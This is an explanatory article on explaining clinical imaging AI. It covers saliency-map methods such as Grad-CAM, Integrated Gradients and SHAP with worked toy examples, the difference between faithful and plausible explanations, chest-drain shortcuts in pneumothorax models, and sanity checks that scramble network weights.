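# Explaining Clinical AI: Saliency Maps, Concept-Based and Language Explanations, and What Regulators Expect

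## What counts as an explanation of a clinical AI model?

Clinical AI models are computer programs that turn patient data into a prediction, such as a disease label or a risk score. Many of them analyse medical images. Most recent ones are neural networks, which developers fit to large numbers of labelled examples instead of programming them with medical rules. These models usually return a prediction without giving a reason. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to supply the reason, in forms ranging from coloured maps laid over an X-ray to paragraphs of text. These are all called "explanations", although they describe rather different things.

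A patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. A neural network analyzes the patient's chest X-ray and outputs "pneumothorax, 0.91". A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The radiologist who has to sign the report would like to know what in the image produced this output.

### From pixels to 0.91

The network that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues described in *CheXNet* (2017) is typical. Its input is an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 brightness values, which pass through 121 layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the results, known as activations, to later layers. Activations tend to track edges and textures in early layers and larger patterns in later ones. The last layer produces one number per disease, fourteen in the full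 version of CheXNet, and a sigmoid function converts each number into a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.91.

Training sets the network's weights. The training program compares the network's score for an X-ray with the correct label and computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over tens of thousands of images. The same calculus can give, for each pixel, how much the pneumothorax score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Many saliency maps start from these pixel gradients.

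In one sense nothing is hidden, because anyone who has the file can print the model's millions of weights and redo the calculation. But no single weight stands for "edge of the collapsed lung". Nearly every weight contributes to the scores for all fourteen diseases, and its effect on the scores for one image depends on how it combines with the other weights for that image. A radiologist who learns that weight number 3,041,882 equals −0.07 therefore learns nothing about the patient.

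In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) explain that a model's score is a real probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all cases that score *p*, a fraction *p* have the disease. With a calibrated model, 91 of every 100 patients scoring 0.91 would have a pneumothorax. They trained classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a network that learned from chest X-rays and medical text. The classifiers ranked patients well, but all were miscalibrated to some degree. Even a well-calibrated score would only help the radiologist judge how far to believe the prediction, without explaining why the network made it.

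Explanation was less of a problem for older hospital tools such as early warning scores, which follow fixed rules. *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody thought such rules needed a separate explanation. Deep networks changed this, and heat maps came into use with them; CheXNet already had them in 2017. Researchers were slower to check the heat maps. A review for radiologists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), cites a count of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021 that used deep learning. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

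### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation in radiology is the saliency map, a heat map over the image that scores how much each region contributed to the prediction. On the example X-ray, it might show a red patch over the top of the right lung. Rajpurkar and colleagues published such a map for a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax and a chest tube, with a radiologist's caption stating that the model had detected the abnormal lung. The map shows which region mattered, but the reader has to guess what in that region mattered. A red patch at the top of the lung is equally consistent with a network that responds to the thin line of the lung's edge and one that responds to a tube passing through the same area.

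A concept-based explanation accounts for a model's prediction in terms that clinicians already use. For example, a pneumothorax score might be high because the network detected a visible lung edge and no lung markings beyond it. Someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, and the explanation will not include any cue they left out.

A language explanation is a reason written by a language model or a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text), such as "A pleural line is visible on the right with no lung markings beyond it, consistent with pneumothorax." It looks similar to a concept-based explanation, but a concept method measures something inside the network or requires the network to use the concept to compute its score, whereas a text generator can produce the sentence because radiologists' reports contain many like it.

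Explanation by example shows an earlier case that the network treats as similar to the new one, such as an archived X-ray with a confirmed pneumothorax. How useful the example is depends largely on what "similar" means. Clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues remarked that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways.

Another type of explanation is the counterfactual image, a minimally altered version of the X-ray that changes the model's prediction. It is reassuring if the altered image shows the same chest with the lung expanded to the wall again and the score drops to 0.08, because this suggests the model is responding to the collapsed lung. If the only visible change is that a tube has disappeared, the model may be relying on the tube instead.

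Most saliency maps, and many explanations of the other kinds, are post-hoc, which means they are produced after the prediction, for a model that was not designed to be understood. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose own computation serves as the explanation. For the pneumothorax case, this could be a network that first estimates "visible lung edge" and "absent lung markings" and then combines the two in a simple weighted sum. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because it is described that way. Their example is attention, a component of many networks that assigns a weight to each part of the input. Researchers at first treated these weights as a readable explanation of the model, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Similarly, someone would have to check that the unit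 named "visible lung edge" in the X-ray network responds to lung edges.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for tissue slides, divides them into local explanations, which concern an individual case, and global ones, which concern the model's behaviour across a population. "Why did this X-ray score 0.91?" is a local question. "What does the network generally rely on when it reports a pneumothorax?" is a global one, and the answers can differ. For example, a network that relies heavily on chest tubes overall must have used something else for a patient who has none.

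### What accuracy figures leave out

Hospitals and regulators judge a network first by how often it is right. To measure this, they set a cut-off score, say 0.5, above which the software flags the X-ray. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

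None of these figures explains why a model gives the output it does. The standard example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a public re-creation of CheXNet with an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to let the trapped air out, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed and treated. The AUC was 0.94 for the 80% of pneumothoraces in the test images that had a drain, but 0.77 for the untreated ones, which can be fatal.

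The drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap, with an AUC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Pedersen and colleagues measured a much smaller gap in the newer MedCLIP classifiers, 0.840 against 0.812. But they relied partly on automatic labels for the drains, and three of the five images they inspected by eye contained a drain that the labels had missed, so the small gap is weak evidence that these classifiers don't rely on the shortcut.

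### Faithful, plausible, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is the usual reference for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. They trace this use of "faithful" back to 1985, and work on clinical models still draws on their distinction, for instance *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). Medicine needs a further standard, usefulness, which is whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

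Suppose that the score of 0.91 rests mostly on a chest drain. A heat map that highlights the drain is faithful, but a radiologist would find it implausible because a drain is not a sign of a collapsed lung. The map is still useful, because the radiologist can see from it that the score deserves little weight. A heat map that highlights the edge of the lung instead is plausible but unfaithful. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, a map may overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image, the preprocessing or the built-in tendencies of the network, even if the model did not use the lesion as evidence. The radiologist cannot tell from the map alone whether this has happened. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) describes the result as deception, because the user believes in a rationale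 that the model does not follow.

Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness. A printout of all the model's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but a clinician cannot use it. An unfaithful explanation can still improve decisions, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system that explains a text classifier by highlighting words. It highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the classifier when they see highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. An X-ray version would highlight the lung when the score is right and the shoulder when it is wrong. Any correlation between good-looking maps and correct predictions, even an unintended one, has some of the same effect, so better decisions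 do not prove that an explanation is faithful.

Plausibility and faithfulness need different tests. To test plausibility, researchers ask clinicians or measure localisation, which is how well the highlighted region overlaps the abnormality that experts marked. To test faithfulness, they have to intervene on the model, for example by covering the highlighted region to see whether the 0.91 falls. Jacovi and Goldberg want human opinion kept entirely out of the faithfulness test, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so they would rather researchers reported degrees of it. *WeNLEX* (2026), which generates written explanations for a chest X-ray classifier, follows the principle to the extent that it scores faithfulness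 and plausibility separately.

Testing whether an explanation is useful requires a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, for instance, ten radiologists staged lung cancers on scans. They first worked alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI recommendation and again after seeing an explanation. This order makes changes in their answers easy to see, but the explanation always comes with an extra look at the scan, which may account for some of those changes. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends comparing people with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same.

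Researchers must also decide what such a study should count. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following wrong AI advice, as when the radiologist accepts the 0.91 even though the supposed lung edge is a fold of skin. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An explanation that merely makes people agree with the software more often will reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance, and average accuracy may hardly change.

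### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Clinicians mostly want explanations that help them defend their decisions. The ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni et al. saw explanation as a way to justify their choices to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features of the patient had driven the prediction, and they also considered the model's stated certainty a kind of explanation. They were less interested in similar past cases because they had little time. Radiologists in Thailand who use chest X-ray software every day gave similar answers in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026). One said, "Heatmap and confidence levels are most useful," and another warned against cluttering the screen.

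Developers want to know whether the network relies on the relevant findings and where it will fail. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) describes how clinicians and developers disagreed during a year of joint design work on a tool that predicts a complication of brain haemorrhage. The developers added Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. One senior physician objected, "I am not a mathematician," and asked whether the result made clinical sense. A colleague saw the white blood cell count listed as a risk factor, knew of no such link and suspected a chance correlation. If a result agreed with established knowledge, the clinicians could trust it without knowing how the model had reached it. This habit is sensible under time pressure, but it tests whether an explanation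 is plausible, and an unfaithful heat map can easily pass that test.

Patients tend to ask their doctor for an explanation. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026), the 34 people in German focus groups wanted an independent diagnosis from the physician and an understandable explanation of the AI's output and of the pros and cons of using it. In the survey *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 201 of 222 respondents said that a doctor who disagrees with the AI should explain why. For the patient with the 0.91, then, the explanation that counts may be the radiologist's reason for overruling the AI, which no method for explaining networks supplies.

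Regulators ask for information about the product more than for reasons in individual cases, and whether they should demand such reasons is disputed. In *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, Shick, Webber and colleagues (2024), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed a definition of transparency that covers a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*.

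## How is a saliency map computed?

Methods for computing saliency maps differ in what they measure. Some measure how the model's score responds to tiny changes in the image, some hide parts of the image and record how the score changes, and some read out weights that the network already computes. Two methods can therefore produce different maps for the same X-ray and the same score of 0.91 without either containing a mistake.

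A toy model with two inputs shows how the methods below differ. Its score, f = x₁·x₂, is zero if either input is zero, much as a network might report a pneumothorax only when it detects both a lung edge and an absence of lung markings beyond it. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the score is 6, and the methods divide this 6 between the two inputs in different ways.

### Pixel gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model simple enough to need no special method. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for very small changes to one particular image it behaves almost like one, and the weights of that approximation are the pixel gradients. The value of the map at each pixel is

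M(pixel) = |∂S/∂(pixel)|

where S is the network's score for the disease before the sigmoid. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the whole map.

In the toy model, the gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which is 3, and the gradient for x₂ equals x₁, which is 2. x₁ therefore ranks as more important, even though the score would be zero if either input were zero. A gradient measures how a small change in an input would affect the score, which is different from what produced the score.

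The difference is greatest when a model saturates. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input is assigned no importance, even though it is the only reason the output is 1. A network may saturate in this way on an obvious pneumothorax, where slightly brightening or darkening any one pixel no longer changes the score.

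Plain gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and found that the gradient for a single pixel swung widely, while the network's answer stayed the same. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat this *n* times and average the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

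Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that the maps were clearest with noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range. Averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies changed little, so a SmoothGrad map takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a plain one. They concede that the speckles might be accurate, because a network could depend on scattered pixels, and averaging would then hide that dependence.

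A saliency map's appearance also depends on how the gradients are displayed. Taking the absolute value, as in the formula for M, makes pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter look the same as pixels that would lower it. A few extreme gradients can also leave the rest of the map almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Two products' heat maps may differ partly because of settings like these.

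### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) avoids the speckle by working on one of the network's late layers instead of on the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, which include CheXNet (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. In the last convolutional layer, the filters respond to fairly complex patterns, and the feature maps still show roughly where each pattern was.

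The method first computes the gradient of the disease score with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer. It then averages the gradients within each map *k* to get one weight per map, αₖ. Finally it adds up the maps Aₖ using these weights and replaces all negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. The first has a 4 in the top-left cell and an averaged gradient of 0.5. The second has a 2 in the bottom-right cell and an averaged gradient of −1. All other cells are zero.

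| Cell | First map × 0.5 | Second map × −1 | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The bottom-right cell contained evidence against the diagnosis, but the finished map shows nothing there. Selvaraju and colleagues left out negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and because maps that included them located objects less well. This makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, where the evidence against "dog" is probably the cat. On a chest X-ray, however, evidence against a pneumothorax might be lung markings that reach the chest wall, which a radiologist would want to know about. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe how to recover such evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients and computing a second map. In the example, this second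 map has a 2 in the bottom-right cell and zeros elsewhere.

Averaging the gradients also loses information. The first map's average of 0.5 could come from four gradients of 0.5, or from a gradient of 2 in the bottom-right cell and zeros elsewhere. In the second case, a small change to the top-left cell would not affect the score, but Grad-CAM still gives that cell a 2. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so it would give the cell 4 × 0 = 0. However, Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM in the breast MRI tests of *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

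Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The user doesn't have to choose a noise level or reference image.

### Why the map cannot outline a small lesion

Convolutional networks progressively shrink their feature maps, by a factor of up to 32 according to *F-CAM* (2021). At that factor, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, or about 2% of the image. If the X-ray covers 40 cm of the patient, a cell is almost 6 cm wide. A lung nodule 2 cm across would be about 11 pixels wide and fill a tenth of a cell.

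To make an overlay, the software stretches the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the image and interpolates between the cell centres. The result looks smooth and detailed, but it still contains only 49 numbers. A single active cell becomes a blob up to 64 pixels wide that fades towards its edges. A nodule in the left corner of the cell can produce the same blob as one in the right corner.

How much this matters depends on the disease. *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020) reports that, on average, an enlarged heart takes up more than 17% of a chest X-ray, or over eight cells, while a nodule takes up much less than 1%. In *Poly-CAM* (2022), a map made from an X-ray of a broken bone with class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, covers the bone fragment and one of the breaks in the bone's surface but also spreads far beyond the fracture.

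A larger input image gives a finer grid. In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023), Grad-CAM maps became more detailed as the images grew to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which at the same shrinkage would give 32 by 32 cells. Localisation improved strongly for the three smallest findings, which were nodules, masses and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but for pneumothorax and enlarged hearts it was best at 256 by 256 pixels. The study counted a detection as correct if its overlap with the annotated box reached only 10% of the area the two covered together, so a correct detection did not have to outline the finding closely.

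Another option is to apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer with a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps were then much worse at distinguishing between classes. F-CAM trains an additional decoder to sharpen the coarse map. The outline looks better, but it depends partly on what the decoder has learned, not only on the classifier that made the prediction.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

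Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by comparing the image with a baseline, a reference image that should contain no evidence for the diagnosis. The software turns the baseline into the real image in small steps and computes the pixel gradients at each step. It then averages each pixel's gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

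IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 credits the input with the full output change of 1.

The pixels' credits add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. If the X-ray scores 0.91 and the baseline 0.02, the credits total 0.89. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps, each needing one gradient calculation, usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total.

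Completeness does not settle which baseline to use, as the toy model shows. From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs grow together. The gradient for x₁ equals x₂, which averages 1.5 along the way, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ equals x₁, which averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. From the baseline (0, 3), x₂ is already at its final value. The gradient for x₁ is 3 all the way, so x₁ gets 2 × 3 = 6, and x₂ gets nothing because it does not change. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 6 because both baselines have a score of zero. The first baseline treats both inputs as missing, while the second measures what x₁ adds when x₂ is already there. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains, every baseline carries an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

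Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline image for object recognition, because black signals that no object is present. On a conventional X-ray, black also means air, which absorbs very little of the beam. A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the X-ray has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit, however much it affected the network's output. That makes black a particularly bad choice for pneumothorax, which appears as a dark pocket of air. The network may rely heavily on this pocket, but the pixels there can receive little or no credit, while bright structures such as ribs and chest drains can receive plenty. A radiologist might conclude from such a map that the network relies on the drain when it doesn't.

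The signs of the credits are also hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again with a black baseline. The edges of the lesions received positive credit and the interiors negative credit, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But many of these lesions are dark spots, and brightening the inside of a dark spot makes it less visible, so a network that responds to the whole spot could produce the same pattern.

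Other baselines have their own problems. A white baseline gives no credit to white pixels. An average of the training images is closer to a real X-ray but still may not look like any actual patient's. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises the concern that the path from a black image to the original passes through images unlike any in the training data, where the network's gradients may mean very little. Using a blurred copy of the original as the baseline can keep the images along the path closer to the training data.

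For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that a suitable baseline should not only have a low score but also be a plausible medical image that closely resembles the patient's own. A counterfactual image meets this description, in this case the same chest with the lung expanded again. Credit then goes to the pixels that differ between the two images, including the dark pocket. This is probably the most sensible baseline for a pneumothorax, but another model has to generate it, and any pixel that model leaves unchanged gets no credit. If the classifier relies on a chest drain and the generated image still contains the drain, the map will not show that reliance.

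### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods for convolutional networks need no gradients. They change the image, run the model again and compare the scores, so they work even when the user has no access to the model's internals.

Occlusion is the easiest method to understand. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. The model runs once for each position, so moving a 32-pixel-wide square across a 224-by-224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 625 runs, with 25 positions in each direction.

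Occlusion tests one patch at a time, so it misjudges patches whose effects depend on each other. In the toy model, setting either input to zero removes the whole score, so each gets a credit of 6, and the total is twice the actual score. If either a lung edge or a chest drain is enough to produce a network's score and the X-ray shows both, hiding only one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Choosing a filler is difficult for the same reason as choosing a baseline, since the network might process a grey square over a pocket of air as solid tissue.

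LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME creates many versions of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, that predicts the model's scores from the list of visible superpixels, by minimizing

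Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this formula, z is an altered image, z′ is the list of superpixels still visible in it, and π(z) is a weight that increases as z gets closer to the original image. The explanation is the set of superpixels with the largest weights in g, for example the top ten.

In 2016 this took about ten minutes per image for Inception, a large image network of the time. Faster hardware has reduced the wait, but each explanation still requires many runs of the model, and a different random sample can give somewhat different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding superpixels cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling a photo "retro" because of its sepia tone. An X-ray model that relied on the image's overall exposure would pose the same problem.

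SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply the rule to the inputs of a model. The credit of region *i* is the average change in the score when the region joins a set S of other regions:

φᵢ = Σ s!(M − s − 1)!/M! × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

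The sum covers every set S that does not contain region *i*, *s* is the number of regions in S, and M is the total number of regions. The factorials make the sum equal to region *i*'s average contribution when the regions are added in every possible order. In the toy model, starting from zero, the first input added contributes nothing and the second contributes 6, so each input averages 3 over the two orders.

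Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of credits, only Shapley values have three properties: the credits add up to the score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Other methods can still be reasonable. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input at 1, because raising the other would not raise the score. Shapley values give each input half, because removing either one would bring the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

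Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most images. An X-ray divided into just 49 regions has 2⁴⁹ possible sets of regions, about 563 trillion. Kernel SHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee propose, samples some of these sets and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with a particular formula for π that makes the fitted weights approach the Shapley values. The software also has to fill in the regions missing from each set. It typically uses values from other training examples, as if the regions were independent of each other, so the resulting X-ray can combine parts of several patients' chests.

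### Attention maps for transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. An extra classification token collects information from the whole image, and the network computes its prediction from this token. The simplest attention map shows how much weight the classification token gave to each square in the last layer. This map takes almost no extra computation because the network already calculates these weights to make its prediction.

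By the last layer, however, the token for a square no longer describes only that square. Suppose that in the first layer, token 1 takes in information only from token 2, and in the second layer, the classification token attends only to token 1. The attention map will highlight square 1, although some of the information came from square 2.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the information back with a method called attention rollout. Each layer adds the incoming information to what a token already contains, so they represent a layer as an equal mix of its attention weights W and the identity matrix I, which stands for every token keeping its own content:

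A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives each square's share in the classification token. In the example, half of token 1's content is its own and half comes from token 2. The classification token takes half of its content from token 1, so squares 1 and 2 each get a share of 0.25. The remaining 0.5 is the classification token's original content. This step adds little computation.

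Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, these effects had an average correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. In a second language model, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout improves on raw attention, but it leaves out everything the layers do to a token besides attention.

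Neither kind of attention map is specific to a diagnosis. A transformer that scores an X-ray for fourteen diseases produces only one attention map, so the map for "pneumothorax" is also the map for "enlarged heart". Gradient attention rollout, one of the methods in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, produces a map for one chosen class by weighting the attention with that class's gradients. Developers can also adapt Grad-CAM, as *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) does, by taking the activations and gradients from the last transformer layer instead of the last convolutional layer.

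### The methods that researchers show to clinicians

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Many studies used several methods, for a total of 101 uses. Grad-CAM accounted for 20, more than twice as many as any other method.

| Method | What a high value means | Cost of one map | Uses (of 101) |
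|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Late-layer features here raise the score | One forward and part of a backward pass | 20 |
| SHAP | This region raises the score on average across combinations | 2ᴹ runs for M regions if exact; fewer with sampling | 9 |
| LIME | This region has a large weight in a simple local model | Many runs on altered images | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | This pixel accounts for much of the difference from the baseline | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | 6 |
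| Plain gradients | A small change to this pixel would change the score | One backward pass | 5 |
| SmoothGrad | The same, averaged over noisy copies | About 50 backward passes | 4 |
| Occlusion | Hiding this patch lowers the score | One run per position | 2 |
| Attention maps | The classification token drew heavily on this square | Almost nothing extra | 2 |

Gradient-based methods, including several variants of Grad-CAM, make up 45 of the 101 uses. Grad-CAM probably leads largely because it is fast, has few settings and produces smooth maps that are easy to lay over a scan. X-rays were the most common type of image, used in 20 of the 51 studies, and a 7 by 7 grid is least adequate for small findings on X-rays.

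## Do saliency maps show what the model used?

Nobody has a correct saliency map to compare the others with, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They randomize the network's weights to see whether the map changes, compare the map with radiologists' outlines, or hide the highlighted pixels to see whether the model's score falls. These tests detect different faults, and several saliency methods pass one and fail another.

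### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network has to depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps meet this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the last layer back to the first, and recomputed the maps after each step. Once all the weights are random, nothing the network learned remains, so if its map of a bird photo looks the same as before, the original map did not show what the network had learned about birds.

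Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both kinds looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single convolutional layer with one random filter produces different gradients at edges than in uniform areas. The border of a collapsed lung on an X-ray is also an edge, so a map of edges could look like a good explanation for a pneumothorax score.

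With Integrated Gradients, the bird's outline stayed visible after several randomization steps because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which makes features of the image appear in the map. But the pattern of positive and negative credits lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. Software that displays only the size of the credits, not their sign, would hide this change.

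In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95%. If a map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit.

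*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-rays and got rather different results. The methods it added included XRAI, which groups the credits from Integrated Gradients into regions.

| Method | Photographs and digits (Adebayo) | Pneumothorax (Arun) | Pneumonia (Arun) |
|---|---|---|---|
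| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Pass (label test) | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

Both teams scrambled Inception v3, so the disagreement probably comes from the images and the passing criterion. Under Arun and colleagues' rule, a method passed if the scrambled network's map resembled the original less than the maps of two random patients resembled each other. A method whose maps look similar for every patient can pass easily. The similarity measure also matters. On one of Adebayo and colleagues' measures, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation maps did.

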